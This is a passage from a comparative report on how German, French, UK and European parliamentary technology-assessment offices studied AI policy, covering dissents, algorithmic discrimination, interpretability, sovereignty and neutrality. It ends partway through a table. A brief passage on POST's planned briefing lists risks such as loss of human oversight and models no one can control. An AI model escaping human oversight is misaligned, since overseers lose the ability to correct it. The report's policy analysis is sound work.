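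Schröder compared the report with 21 trade union positions on AI and judged that the commission agreed with 15 and partly agreed with four. Many of the 15 were broad, such as that AI must meet ethical, democratic and social standards. The two it did not take up, state-supported part-time training and protection for whistleblowers, were more specific. This is one participant's assessment, but it is what one would expect from a negotiation, in which a principle is easier to accept than a measure that someone has to pay for. The commission did accept some specific demands, including labels for chatbots and support for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

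Members who could not accept a passage could write a dissent. The Bundestag's summary has seven chapters of recommendations and notes dissents to three of them:

| Chapter | Who dissented | What the chapter recommended, among other things |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), with six experts | Preserve the balance between privacy and innovation in EU data protection law; consider making it a crime to deliberately identify people from anonymised data |
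| Business and work | The Left, with one expert | Support start-ups; update co-determination; set up an expert commission on social security |
| People and society | Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), with four experts | Tax platforms' AI-based services; limit political microtargeting; restrict automatic upload filters |

The Christian Democrats were the largest group in parliament and led the government, so even a recommendation in the summary might lack the support of the party best placed to carry it out. Party groups choose the experts for an Enquete commission, and the signatures show that many of these experts sided with a party when the commission split.

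Some disagreements appear in footnotes. One footnote in the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“* (2019), the business group's preliminary summary, records a minority's objection that the state should support only AI that promotes the common good, not AI as such. This objection concerns the basic purpose of AI policy, but a reader could easily miss it.

However, dissents let a party support most of a report without accepting every passage, so the other parties don't have to weaken the text until everyone agrees.

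### TAB on discrimination by algorithms

TAB has worked outside the Bundestag's administration since 1990, an arrangement the Bundestag chose partly to reduce the risk of party-political influence and partly to keep TAB close to existing research. In the same month that the commission reported, TAB published a paper by Kolleck and Orwat (2020), *Mögliche Diskriminierung durch algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme und maschinelles Lernen*, on possible discrimination by algorithms and machine learning. According to TAB's *Discrimination by algorithms and what to do about it*, the central question was whether such systems decide more or less fairly than people, and how to prevent discrimination.

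Kolleck and Orwat used four case studies, on job placement, medical care, criminal justice and the automated recognition of people. They found that unequal treatment by algorithms often continues a pattern that existed before computers. For example, Austria's employment service developed a program to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work. It gave women lower scores than otherwise similar men because women had done worse in the labour market. Such a score can be statistically accurate and still pass on the effects of earlier discrimination.

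They also found that people, and even courts, often disagree about whether a difference in treatment is discriminatory. The dispute over a program that US courts used to predict reoffending shows why. Critics found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than White ones. The company that made it replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups, and both claims can be true at once.

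Suppose a program labels 50 of 100 people in one group as high-risk, and 20 of 100 in another. In both groups, 60 percent of those labelled go on to reoffend, so the label is equally reliable. But suppose also that 40 people in the first group and 20 in the second reoffend overall. The program has then wrongly labelled 20 of the 60 people in the first group who did not reoffend (33 percent), and only 8 of the 80 in the second (10 percent). When groups reoffend at different rates, a program that makes mistakes generally can't give both groups equally reliable labels and equal rates of wrongful labelling, so someone has to choose between these two kinds of fairness.

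TAB set out several possible remedies. One was a duty to label algorithmic decision systems, so that people know when one is being used on them. Another was to evaluate a system's likely effects and apply stricter controls where more is at stake, which is close to the risk-based approach that divided the Enquete commission. TAB could describe this approach as one of several options without having to win votes for it.

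### Ten weeks to assess ChatGPT

On February 10, 2023, the Bundestag's research committee asked for a study of ChatGPT and similar systems (TAB, *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems*, 2023). Albrecht delivered the study, *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (2023), ten weeks later, on April 21, whereas a full TAB report often takes about two years. The committee needed it for a public session with experts on April 26 (TAB, *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag*, 2023). The study came out nearly two months before the GAO's first short briefing on generative AI.

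ChatGPT can quickly produce essays, computer programs, poems and jokes, according to EPTA's *ChatGPT and other computational models of language processing*. ChatGPT builds an answer by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next, so a fluent answer can still be false.

According to *Textgenerierende KI und gute wissenschaftliche Praxis* (2023), an article in a German library journal, Albrecht covered the state of the technology, its possibilities and limits, and its uses in business, health care and law. The committee had asked for a special focus on schools, universities and vocational training. *Generative AI*, Helmholtz's interview with Albrecht, summarises the dilemma for education: a chatbot makes both cheating and access to knowledge easier. A teacher who bans it may therefore stop some pupils from cheating but deprive others of help.

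Ten weeks were enough to explain the technology and its likely uses, but ChatGPT had been available for less than five months, so there could be no good evidence on how it affects learning over several years. An early overview was probably more useful to the committee than a more solid study that arrived after schools had already made their decisions.

### From chatbots to agents

In February 2025 TAB published *Large Action Models* (Hille 2025), a short profile of AI systems that carry out tasks for their users. It focused on a design that combines neural networks with symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and concepts. Such a model turns a user's request into actions in other software, such as operating a booking site to buy a train ticket. The profile covered the trend toward AI agents early, but most agents now in wide use rely instead on general language models with access to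 tools.

TAB has since begun a broader project on the potential and risks of AI agents. EPTA lists it as new, so it is probably still at an early stage.

In November 2025, TAB issued guidelines for its own staff on using generative AI in their scientific work, from planning a study to presenting the results (TAB, 2025).

### Which conclusions of 2020 survived generative AI

The commission deliberately concentrated on systems already in use or realistic within a few years, and it considered human-level AI very unlikely in the short or medium term. ChatGPT appeared 25 months after the commission's report. In *Nicht besonders clever*, Hoffmann (2020) had already criticised the commission for lacking convincing answers about AI in journalism, including programs that write articles. Such programs were then entering only certain parts of journalism, but by 2023 anyone with a web browser could use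 one.

Generative AI most weakened the case for leaving supervision mainly to each sector's own authorities. A medical regulator can check a program that reads X-rays, but hospitals, banks and schools may all use the same language model, and none of their regulators is responsible for the model itself. The EU had to add separate duties for general-purpose models to the AI Act.

The commission's emphasis on data also looks incomplete. It hoped German companies would share their data and so reduce the advantage of the large American platforms. But developers trained language models largely on text from the public internet, and the huge cost of computing power became a major obstacle for smaller competitors. The commission did identify a lack of European computing power as a problem. It was too optimistic when it described European AI research as on a par with that of the United States and China,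 at least judged by who builds the leading models.

Later evidence has supported the commission's warning about energy use. The commission cited an estimate that training one very large neural network could cause more than 300 tonnes of carbon emissions. The GAO later reported a figure nearly 30 times as high for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

TAB's account of discrimination still applies to generative models because they also learn from records of what people have written and done. Its proposal to match controls to the stakes is harder to apply to a chatbot, because users may ask it for a recipe and then for help in choosing whom to dismiss. In *Generative KI für TA*, a paper from the Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB, Eppler and Heil (2025) argue more generally that the structural risks of generative AI remain even as developers improve it.

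The commission's argument about discretionary decisions has become more important. In 2020 the usual problem was that a neural network gave no reasons. A chatbot can now write plausible reasons for refusing someone a hardship payment, but these may not be what led to the refusal. A court that relied on them could approve a decision without learning how the system had reached it.

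## What did the French parliamentary office conclude about AI?

The deputies and senators of OPECST, the French office, published a report on AI in March 2017 and another in November 2024, and updated the second in April 2026. In 2017 they mainly wanted to calm public fears. By 2024 they were more worried that France depended on American companies for the technology. In 2026 they called for strict enforcement of European rules that they had earlier described as complex and bad for innovation.

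### What it means for politicians to write the report

OPECST appoints some of its members as rapporteurs to lead each study, and they may start with a feasibility study. They then hold hearings, make visits, sign the report and defend it before their colleagues.

The 2024 report had four rapporteurs from different parties, according to OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 198* (2024), the minutes of the meeting that adopted it. One of them, Huguette Tiegna, lost her seat in July 2024 after a year of work. Only sitting members may sign, so her name is not on the report. The three who signed were Alexandre Sabatou of the far-right National Rally, Patrick Chaize of the conservative Republicans and Corinne Narassiguin of the Socialists.

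OPECST members can reject a text from their rapporteurs. On April 30, 2026, a note on the insecticide acetamiprid failed on a six-to-six vote, even though both of its rapporteurs supported it. OPECST cancelled a press conference planned for that afternoon.

Adoption by the office shows real political support for a report, but perhaps less than the word "unanimous" suggests. The minutes list only ten of the office's 36 members as present when it adopted the 2024 report, and three of the ten were the report's rapporteurs.

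### The 2017 report

The Senate's economic affairs committee asked for the first report, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (de Ganay and Gillot, 2017), in February 2016. Its rapporteurs were a Republican deputy and a Socialist senator, and OPECST adopted it unanimously.

In *Toward a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence*, de Ganay and Gillot thought AI would be mostly beneficial, and that people resisted it largely because of "unfounded alarmist visions" and a lack of understanding. They also dismissed as fantasy the idea that superintelligence was imminent. In the English summary, they traced the alarm to an open letter that 700 researchers and entrepreneurs signed in January 2015, and claimed that it had no scientific basis or serious argument behind it. This is unfair, because the letter mainly called for research on making AI reliable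 and beneficial, and came with a detailed list of research topics.

The three adjectives in the title organise their 15 proposals:

- *Controlled* AI is as safe, transparent and fair as possible. They proposed a charter for AI and robotics, ethics courses for students and a national institute to lead public debate on ethics. They wanted to avoid excessive legal constraints on research, and thought any law should be European or international.
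- *Useful* AI respects humanist values and benefits the public. They wanted more basic and public research, European "champions", a French centre of excellence and more women in the field.
- *Demystified* AI is AI that people understand. They proposed lessons in schools, public campaigns, television programmes and vigilance about "extravagant and alarmist uses" of the concept.

Better public understanding is a sensible aim, but it would not necessarily make people less afraid. De Ganay and Gillot themselves discussed biased data, algorithms that no one can explain, changes to the labour market and the power of a few large platforms. Learning about these problems might reasonably make someone more worried.

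### How the 2024 report explains language models

The second report, *ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024), is much more technical and explains how a language model handles text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings have similar lists. An attention mechanism then takes account of the surrounding words. This helps the model to treat the French word *avocat* as "lawyer" in a sentence about a court and as "avocado" in one about a salad. The model learns from huge amounts of text by predicting parts of it, so people don't have to label the data first.

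Developers then fine-tune this general model for particular uses and build it into a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on the model GPT-4. The distinction between model and system matters for regulation because the EU's AI Act treats uses and models separately.

The rapporteurs use the term "super-statistics" for AI that generalises from examples. Even billions of examples can't rule out an exception. With older, rule-based symbolic AI, people can check the reasoning. In their summary, Sabatou and colleagues conclude that combining the two approaches will be indispensable. The philosopher Daniel Andler, a member of OPECST's scientific council, was sceptical when an expert made a similar case at a later hearing, transcribed in OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 222* (2026). He pointed out that combining them would require solving the problems that symbolic AI had failed to overcome fifty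 years earlier.

### Concentration and sovereignty

The rapporteurs describe an AI supply chain of about ten stages, from energy and silicon to chips, data centres, models and applications. American companies dominate it, and Nvidia supplies the graphics processors they all need. Two-thirds of chips come from Taiwan. France's public supercomputer Jean Zay was due to have 1,456 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, when Elon Musk's xAI already had 100,000 and planned to double that.

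One figure in the summary is probably a mistake. The rapporteurs write that Nvidia will need revenue of $600 billion to recover its investment, but Nvidia sells the chips, and the companies that buy them have to earn the money back.

The French parliamentary office fears that France could become a "digital colony" and argues that a good French AI is better than a very good foreign one. This argument makes sense for a hospital or ministry that could not cope if a foreign supplier cut it off, but less so for a small business that just wants the best tool.

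They also state that private research, mainly American, dominates the field. The computer scientist Jean Ponce told OPECST in 2026 that this was false, at least for computer vision and robotics, which he knows well. He accepted that universities struggle to get enough computing power for large language models. France's dependence may therefore vary a lot between kinds of AI.

### Work and culture

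The rapporteurs found a near-consensus that AI would change tasks and occupations more than replace workers, although studies disagreed about how much. They were also unsure about AI's effect on economic growth. The French Treasury thought it was too early to give figures, and computers had taken a long time to show up in productivity statistics. Less than 18 months later, Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of the research institute Inria told OPECST that some senior programmers hardly wrote code any more, and that a US Federal Reserve report showed effects on the hiring of young programmers.

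In the chapter on culture, which has no real equivalent in the GAO's reports, the rapporteurs expect AI to spread American culture and weaken other languages, because developers train the main models largely on English text. They urge the French not to "give our tongue to ChatGPT", a pun on a French idiom for giving up on a riddle. They also worry that people who rely on such systems will come to think alike, generalising from examples and neglecting deduction.

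This second worry is more speculative, and some of the evidence for it is poor. Narassiguin told her colleagues that millennials can pay attention for nine seconds on average, compared with eight for a goldfish, a popular comparison with no good research behind it. The summary also describes the effects of AI and screens on small children's thinking as irreversible, without citing a study. Outside peer reviewers, whom POST uses, would probably have questioned both claims.

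### Comparing countries and international bodies

The rapporteurs compared French policy with that of six other EU countries and eleven outside the EU, including the United States, China, India and Brazil. They admired Finland for teaching the public about AI, Spain for protecting its language and culture, and the Netherlands for bringing companies, universities and government together in a coalition with seven regional centres.

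Sabatou and colleagues harshly criticized France's AI strategy and concluded that no one was really in charge of it. The government launched a plan in January 2017 and soon abandoned it. Its replacement, announced in March 2018 with €1.5 billion, paid for research institutes and supercomputers, but the national audit court found in 2023 that France had continued to fall behind. The national coordinator had no real authority, and the post was repeatedly vacant.

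The office counted about ten projects for governing AI worldwide, by bodies including the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe, and thought this was too many.

### The 18 recommendations

Five recommendations were for the AI summit that France was to host in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025:

1. recognise a broad approach to AI and give up the one focused exclusively on risks
2. put global governance of AI under a single organisation, the UN
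3. begin a global framework covering the whole supply chain, drawing on work by the OECD and the EU
4. announce a cooperation programme that includes at least France, Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain
5. give parliament a bigger part in organising the summit, with a deputy and a senator on its steering committee

The first proposal was partly redundant because President Macron had already chosen five themes for the summit, only one of which was trustworthy AI. The rapporteurs wanted to add education and digital sovereignty.

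The other 13 were about national policy. The most ambitious was to develop an independent French or European industry at every stage of the supply chain. Others were to put someone senior in charge of AI policy, train everyone from schoolchildren to workers, hold national talks with unions and employers, reform copyright, and build databases of French-language culture. The rapporteurs also objected to European countries choosing experts from American or Chinese companies to represent them on committees that set AI standards.

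The summary gives a cost for only one of these, €3.75 million a year to revive Confiance.ai, a programme that helped manufacturers use trustworthy AI. Building a whole industry would cost far more, and the rapporteurs thought the government was unlikely to find the €27 billion over five years that its AI commission had proposed. The last recommendation was to have OPECST monitor the government's AI policy, which it is well placed to do, although it was recommending itself for the role.

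### Where members disagreed

Unlike the German Enquete commission, OPECST did not attach formal dissents, but it printed the adoption debate at the back of the report. The debate shows that the rapporteurs understood some of their own recommendations differently.

Sabatou wanted France to do as much as possible by itself and pointed to its high-speed trains and nuclear power stations. Narassiguin thought sovereignty made more sense at the European level. She wanted France to look for niches, as the Dutch had, because the Americans were too far ahead in some areas. The phrase "French or European" allowed both to sign but leaves open which of the two the government should fund.

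A similar disagreement lay behind the recommendation on the UN. Senator Anne-Catherine Loisier warned against regulating AI before France had built up its own companies. Sabatou agreed and said the rapporteurs had proposed the UN for this reason, as the EU was not necessarily the best level for regulation. But Narassiguin expected no binding UN rules in the near future, because American and Chinese interests conflict. She defended European regulation, arguing that companies can use it to show customers that their products are safe. If she was right about the UN, waiting for it would have meant having few rules for some time.

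Daniel Salmon, a Green senator, objected to the first recommendation because it could suggest that OPECST wanted to hide AI's risks. He voted for the report anyway. The office's president, Senator Stéphane Piednoir, replied that the rapporteurs wanted to include AI's benefits without neglecting its risks.

Members also asked about practical problems. Senator Florence Lassarade said that hospitals had mismatched, improvised software, which kept them from benefiting fully from AI. Sabatou replied that AI can detect tumours, and Lassarade repeated that she was asking about obsolete software. When a deputy asked about electricity, Chaize said there were no serious studies of AI's environmental impact, only conflicting estimates. Yet the summary he had signed describes that impact as considerable and as a threat to climate targets.

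### What changed in 2026

OPECST returned to the subject with a public hearing on April 2, 2026. On April 30, Sabatou and Narassiguin presented their conclusions, which members adopted unanimously. Narassiguin told OPECST that parts of the 2024 report were already obsolete, though she didn't list them.

Their view of the pace of progress had clearly changed. In November 2024 Sabatou had told members that AI might be slowing down, although better designs could prevent this. Now he said its performance was improving exponentially. The main reason was reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Patrick Pérez, who runs the AI laboratory Kyutai, told the hearing that language models had gone from primary school to university level in some fields within a year.

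The rapporteurs nevertheless called these models' reasoning an illusion, a point several experts had already made. Laurent Simon, a computer scientist, compared the chain of steps to a novel in which a character explains his thoughts, and noted that a model can reason wrongly and still reach the right answer. That possibility is a good reason to check a model's work, but it doesn't show that the model can't solve hard problems. Gerbeau told the same hearing that proofs which would once have taken some of his colleagues weeks now took hours, and Piednoir hoped AI might help prove very old mathematical conjectures.

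World models instead learn how an environment behaves, such as how a stone falls or what happens when a robot moves, so that a machine can predict the results of its actions. Ponce, who has worked on them with the French AI researcher Yann LeCun, said these models had so far succeeded only at fairly simple robotics tasks. The rapporteurs reported great hopes for them but recommended funding varied basic research because no one could predict the next breakthrough.

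The office backed "frugal AI", which means getting good results with smaller models, fewer data centres and less energy. This was already a goal in 2024 and later became central to the office's plan for sovereignty. Sabatou had asked the experts whether frugality was just an excuse for Europe's lower investment, and they all said no. A drone or a phone, for instance, needs a small model. But Simon explained that a model must first learn language from an enormous amount of text, and that this stage can't be frugal. If French companies make small models by trimming large American or Chinese ones, they will still depend on the developers of the large models.

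Two left-wing deputies raised other problems. Arnaud Saint-Martin thought a huge data centre planned for his constituency with money from Abu Dhabi would be neither frugal nor sovereign. Maxime Laisney said the recommendations did not address who should decide which technologies to develop. Sabatou replied that it was hard to know in advance which technologies would succeed, and that their use would be the guide.

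The rapporteurs also changed their emphasis on regulation. In 2024 they had criticised the EU's rules as complex and unhelpful to innovation. In their seventh and last recommendation, they now called for ensuring strict compliance with French and European rules on AI, and Narassiguin wanted penalties for companies that broke them. At the hearing, Arthur Grimonpont of the French Centre for AI Safety had warned that AI companies like public education partly because it shifts responsibility to users. Narassiguin still recommended training, but said users could not be held solely responsible for the dangers. Neither rapporteur explained the change, though Sabatou mentioned that deepfakes had begun to target some of their colleagues.

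## What did the UK Parliament's science office tell members about AI?

Politicians help choose POST's subjects but, unlike in its French counterpart, do not write its briefings or vote on them. Its AI briefings are short, well-referenced accounts of what experts know and where they disagree, but members often have to work out for themselves which side has the better evidence.

### How POST makes a POSTnote

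POST's main product is the POSTnote, a briefing of a few pages on one subject. The head of the office, Bennett (2026), in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*, explains how it makes one. POST has 13 permanent staff, eight of them on research, and can produce about 30 major briefings a year. After its board of members and outside experts has discussed a proposal, POST publishes a call for contributions. A doctoral student on a three-month fellowship usually does much of the research and drafting, with a permanent adviser as supervisor. The formal work takes 13 weeks:

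1. In weeks one to three, they settle the scope and review the literature.
2. In weeks two to five, the fellow interviews up to 15 people from universities, companies, campaign groups, government and parliament.
3. By week eight, they finish a draft of at most 3,600 words, not counting the summary and tables.
4. Two parliamentary colleagues check it, and by week ten it goes to outside reviewers, who have ten working days.
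5. In week 13, the head of POST and a professional editor review the final text.

The outside reviewers include the relevant government department or regulator and any contributor the briefing mentions by name or institution. POST asks them to comment only on impartiality, accuracy and focus. This is a good way to catch misquotations, but the people POST cites are not the most likely to point out weaknesses in their own work.

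POST tells its authors not to draw conclusions or make recommendations. They can add a table of "policy considerations", which are factors a member may want to think about. These go less far than the GAO's policy options. POST also publishes detailed briefings for more urgent needs, called POSTbriefs, and short articles called rapid responses.

### Interpretable machine learning, 2020

POST's *Interpretable machine learning* (2020) is a typical POSTnote of its time, with four pages of text and 134 endnotes. It discusses the black box problem, which also concerned the Bundestag's commission and the GAO. Interpretability is the ability to explain a system's decisions in terms people can understand.

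Developers can achieve this by using a model that is simple enough to understand by design. For example, a bank could use a short list of rules to decide on loans, and anyone could read the rules and see why an applicant failed. Alternatively, developers can build a complex model and explain it afterwards with separate tools. POST describes three:

- A proxy model is a simple imitation of the complex one. Researchers try many inputs on the complex model, record its answers, and build a simpler model that gives roughly the same ones.
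- A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result. If a program classified an X-ray by a hospital's label in the corner, the map might reveal it.
- A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result. A bank could tell a rejected applicant that the system would have approved the loan if their income had been £2,000 higher.

An explanation added afterwards can be wrong about the model. Suppose a proxy model gives the same answer as the original model for 95 of every 100 loan applicants. It can't correctly explain the other five decisions, and even in the 95 cases the two models may agree for different reasons. A model that is understandable by design avoids this problem because people read the same rules the computer follows. POST warned that oversimplified explanations could lead people to think they understand a system and then rely on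 it too much.

Interpretability helps developers find faults and biases, but companies may not want to reveal how valuable software works, and fraudsters can evade a detection program if they learn what it looks for. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, ran a citizens' jury of 36 people. The jurors thought explanations mattered more in recruitment and criminal justice than in health care, where they cared more about accuracy than explanations.

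UK law gave people some rights to information about fully automated decisions with significant effects, though experts disagreed about whether these included a right to an explanation. Experts also pointed out that few significant decisions are fully automated. The Bundestag's commission, which reported the same month, was concerned about the same gap in the law, which arises when AI only advises an official.

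### A disputed passage and its sources

An organisation that chooses an understandable model may have to accept less accurate results. How often this happens is disputed, and POST covered the dispute in three sentences. These are the claims, with the sources from the endnotes:

- For some applications, such as finding anomalies in video, a simpler model may not be as accurate. POST makes this point in its own voice and cites the Royal Society, an ICO article and the ICO's guidance on explaining AI decisions.
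- "Some stakeholders" say that using only interpretable methods would sometimes limit what machine learning can do. POST cites a book by Christoph Molnar, a 2016 workshop paper by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, and a 2019 piece from a site called Data Science Ninja.
- "Others" argue that there is not always a trade-off, and that an interpretable method can often replace a complex one. POST cites one article, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

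The endnotes show that "others" is one person and that "some stakeholders" includes what looks like a blog. Someone who reads only the main text will probably imagine two groups of experts of similar size. A member would want to know who the sources are, even though that does not settle who is right.

The two positions are also compatible, because interpretable methods can limit performance in some cases and match complex models in many others. Members need to know when each is true. According to Rudin, complex models often have little advantage when the data consist of meaningful facts about people, such as age and criminal record. Rudin gave the example of a model with three short rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that was about as accurate as a commercial program US courts used to predict reoffending. POST could have explained this in one more sentence without recommending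 any policy.

POST reported that the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, advised organisations to prefer interpretable methods where possible, especially for decisions with a big effect on someone. This is still good advice for a court or welfare office that wants to score cases, but it is little help to one that wants a chatbot, because no model simple enough to interpret can do what a large language model does. An organisation using a chatbot has to rely on explanations added afterwards, which are less reliable.

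### The explainer and the policy briefing, 2023 and 2024

POST published its general introduction, Gajjar's *Artificial intelligence: An explainer* (2023), on December 14, 2023, just over a year after ChatGPT's release, nearly eight months after TAB's study of ChatGPT and six months after the GAO's first briefing on generative AI. *An explainer* covers how AI works, what it can do, what is driving its progress and what worries people about it, and reports that experts disagree about future AI. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article for the magazine *Science in Parliament*, Gajjar, a POST adviser, wrote that AI was suddenly getting attention because chatbots' output seemed increasingly hard to tell from a person's.

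In January 2024 POST followed the explainer with a POSTnote on AI policy. At the time the UK had no law specifically on AI. In March 2023 the government had chosen a "pro-innovation" approach, in which existing regulators would apply existing laws and consider principles such as safety, transparency and fairness. POST reported that some stakeholders wanted more, including compulsory impact assessments, bans on certain uses, and a right to have a person step in when someone challenges an AI decision. There were also concerns that regulators lacked the staff, expertise and money to regulate AI.

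The last point is probably the most important for Parliament, because the government's approach can't work if the regulators can't carry it out. But POST listed it last in its key points, as one of several concerns, and did not estimate there how large the shortage was.

POST named 19 contributors, including one from Google, one from Google DeepMind, three from the Ada Lovelace Institute (which studies the social effects of data and AI), and others from the Trades Union Congress and the civil liberties group Liberty. Eight of the 19, including the Google employee, also reviewed the text. This breadth is a strength, but because the key points refer to "stakeholders", a reader can't tell from them whether a company, a trade union or a campaign group wanted the bans.

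### Disinformation, jobs, schools and cybersecurity

POST listed disinformation among the policy implications of AI and said that AI has both risks and benefits for democracy. In August 2024, it published a POSTnote on a related subject, trust in news providers.

In October 2024 POST published a set of short articles on issues that Parliament might face over the next five years. It had consulted hundreds of experts and used an AI tool to help process their answers. The article on technology at work reported that automation could make some clerical jobs redundant, and that women do most of this work. It also cited a 2021 government-commissioned report that found AI and automation could bring a net gain in jobs to London and the South East.

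POST's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment* (December 2025) examined how workplaces use AI and how this affects job opportunities and working conditions. One of its sources, the Institute for the Future of Work, found in a survey of 5,000 UK workers that AI increased the intensity of work. The institute also found that automation created more jobs in regions that were better prepared for AI. A survey is good evidence of how people experience their work but weaker evidence that AI made it more intense, since busy workplaces may also be quicker to adopt AI.

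IFOW was both a source for this POSTnote and one of its external reviewers. POST's procedure allows and even encourages this, but a reviewer with no stake in the survey would have been better placed to question it.

On education, POST first published a briefing about the use of AI in teaching and assessment. By the second half of 2026, it was examining a broader question in a POSTnote on how screens and AI affect children's development. A member interested in schools needs both, because a chatbot that helps a teacher plan lessons may raise quite different problems when a child uses it at home.

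In September 2025, POST published a POSTnote on the resilience of the UK's digital infrastructure, timed for a government bill on the subject. *Artificial intelligence for cyber resilience*, a POST rapid response published on June 8, 2026, considered how AI can help protect critical services and the challenges that changing threats create. The GAO's much longer assessment of AI and cybersecurity came out more than five months later.

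### What POST published on AI in 2025 and 2026

| Date | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | POSTnote | Cyber resilience of digital infrastructure |
| December 2025 | POSTnote | AI and employment |
| March 2026 | POSTnote | Data centres and their effects on the environment |
| Spring 2026 | Rapid response | Police use of facial recognition |
| June 2026 | Rapid response | AI for cyber resilience |
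| July 2026 | Rapid response | Estimating people's age from their faces |
| After July 2026 | POSTnote | Children's use of screens and AI |
| After July 2026 | POSTnote | Digital sovereignty, or how far the UK controls its own technology |

POST also published a rapid response in May 2026 on a military targeting system. Most of these briefings cover a particular use of AI or the infrastructure behind it, and none is mainly about AI agents or frontier models. The GAO and TAB both published short pieces on agents in 2025.

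POST is preparing a POSTnote on the future of AI that should fill this gap. POST approved the briefing on July 28, 2026, and it was still forthcoming in late November, according to POST's *Future research*. The call for contributions, reprinted in Research and Innovation Portsmouth's *New inquiry launched into support for jurors in England and Wales* (2026), gives December as the expected date. POST plans to cover world models, self-improving AI, agents and the possibility of AGI. The risks it lists include the loss of human oversight, models that no one can control, and the difficulty of aligning AI with human values.

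The briefing covers a lot in 3,600 words, given that POST devoted four dense pages to interpretability alone in 2020. It may also become outdated quickly, as the GAO's 2025 figure for AI agents did, and POST's *Editorial policy* states that it does not normally update its publications.

### Is it right for POST to stay neutral?

Bennett argues for neutrality mainly because it helps preserve trust. He cites a 2023 systematic review by Ouimet and colleagues, which found that legislators are more likely to use evidence when they know and trust its provider. POST serves every party and covers subjects other than AI, including puberty-suppressing hormones for children, on which it is preparing a briefing. If it supported banning some uses of AI, members who disagreed might also trust it less on hormones.

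This is a good reason not to take sides on policy, though Bennett heads POST and naturally favours its approach. The finding on trust also does not show that making recommendations destroys trust. The GAO makes recommendations in its audits and still works for both parties in Congress, although it mostly tells agencies how to manage their work, which is less divisive than telling Congress what to ban.

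Neutrality also saves time because POST does not have to negotiate a conclusion between parties, a process that took the Bundestag's commission over two years. But a briefing that takes 13 weeks to write can still arrive late if POST starts late, as happened with the AI explainer.

A third reason is that POST may not be qualified to judge. Its eight research staff cover all of science and much of social policy, and Bennett says the office does not need in-depth technical expertise because it draws on outside academics. A doctoral student who has done 15 interviews should probably be cautious about taking a side in a technical dispute. Select committees of members can draw conclusions instead, and the government has to respond to their reports.

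The main drawback is that POST often doesn't weigh the evidence. In the passage on interpretability, it cites a regulator's guidance, a blog and a journal article, and appears to give the claims they support equal standing. POST also doesn't rank risks. Its key points on AI policy list security, privacy, transparency, liability, labour rights, intellectual property and disinformation in a single sentence, which doesn't help a member who has time to pursue only one of them.

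POST can't avoid judgement entirely. Under its editorial policy, the authors and the head of the office decide what to include. Including a claim makes it look worth taking seriously, but readers don't see which claims were left out or the reasons for these decisions.

POST could weigh evidence more openly while staying neutral on policy. In its guidance, it already tells authors to use the most robust evidence and suggests a section on whether the evidence is good enough for making decisions. An author could write that a claim rests on one survey, or that most of the research supports one conclusion, and still leave members to decide what to do.

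Members and their staff can also ask POST about the evidence behind a recent briefing. POST handles these questions in confidence, so an answer that corrects one member's impression won't reach others who read the same briefing.

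## How do national AI debates differ in the joint European reports?

EPTA, the network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies, publishes a joint report each year in which its members describe the situation in their own countries. The October 2024 report was about AI and democracy. Most contributors had similar worries, mainly about disinformation and dependence on a few American companies, but their governments and political parties had reacted very differently.

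### How EPTA makes a joint report

The office that holds EPTA's presidency compiles the joint report from members' contributions (EPTA, 2017). The Norwegian Board of Technology, which advises Norway's parliament, did this for *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (EPTA, 2024). It drew up a questionnaire with three questions on each of three themes: AI in political campaigning and public debate, AI in parliaments and public services, and democratic control of AI. On the first theme, members had to report whether any use of AI in their country had caused controversy, what their government or parliament had done about AI disinformation, and whether they had assessed the subject themselves.

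Nineteen members, including the European Parliament, Catalonia, Japan and the GAO, each wrote a chapter. Three people at the Norwegian office then wrote a summary for policymakers. Representatives of 27 parliaments were expected at the launch in Oslo on October 21, 2024.

The questionnaire was somewhat leading. EPTA introduced each theme with a paragraph that suggested an answer, for instance that a few companies control the leading models and that democracies therefore need new ways to secure access to AI. The chapters from Lithuania and Luxembourg repeat some of these paragraphs word for word. A concern that appears in several chapters may therefore have come from the questionnaire.

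### What the summary concluded

By October 2024 EPTA's members had seen no systematic use of AI to influence elections and no lasting effect on any election. They thought it was too early to dismiss the danger, partly because AI-generated content circulates in private chats where researchers can't easily measure it. They also warned that talk of widespread disinformation can make people distrust accurate information. They favoured "digital resilience", a combination of measures such as teaching people to judge what they see online and prosecuting offenders where necessary.

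Parliaments mostly used AI for simple tasks such as transcribing speeches. France had gone further, with a language model that summarised amendments to bills and sent them to the right committee and ministry. That work had taken one person 6 to 10 hours and now took 15 minutes. Governments still rarely let AI make decisions, and they disagreed about how reliable a chatbot must be before it answers questions from the public.

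On democratic control, the summary describes a rush to build supercomputers and national language models. It also claims, without citing evidence, that if energy, communications and water systems come to depend on AI, they will largely have to run on domestic models for security reasons. The summary is not neutral on this question, because the Norwegian office had already recommended that Norway develop at least one language model from scratch as public infrastructure.

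### Six contributions compared

South Korea belongs to EPTA but did not contribute, so the table includes Japan instead. The last column gives the concern each office stressed most, which is partly a matter of judgement.

| Country and author | Reported incidents | Rules | Parliament's own use of AI | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway (Norwegian Board of Technology) | None in elections, the last of which was in 2021; criticism of Amnesty for AI images of arrests in Colombia | Voluntary guidelines for public bodies; one party has proposed common campaign rules | Transcribes speeches in either form of written Norwegian | Too little computing power and too much reliance on foreign models |
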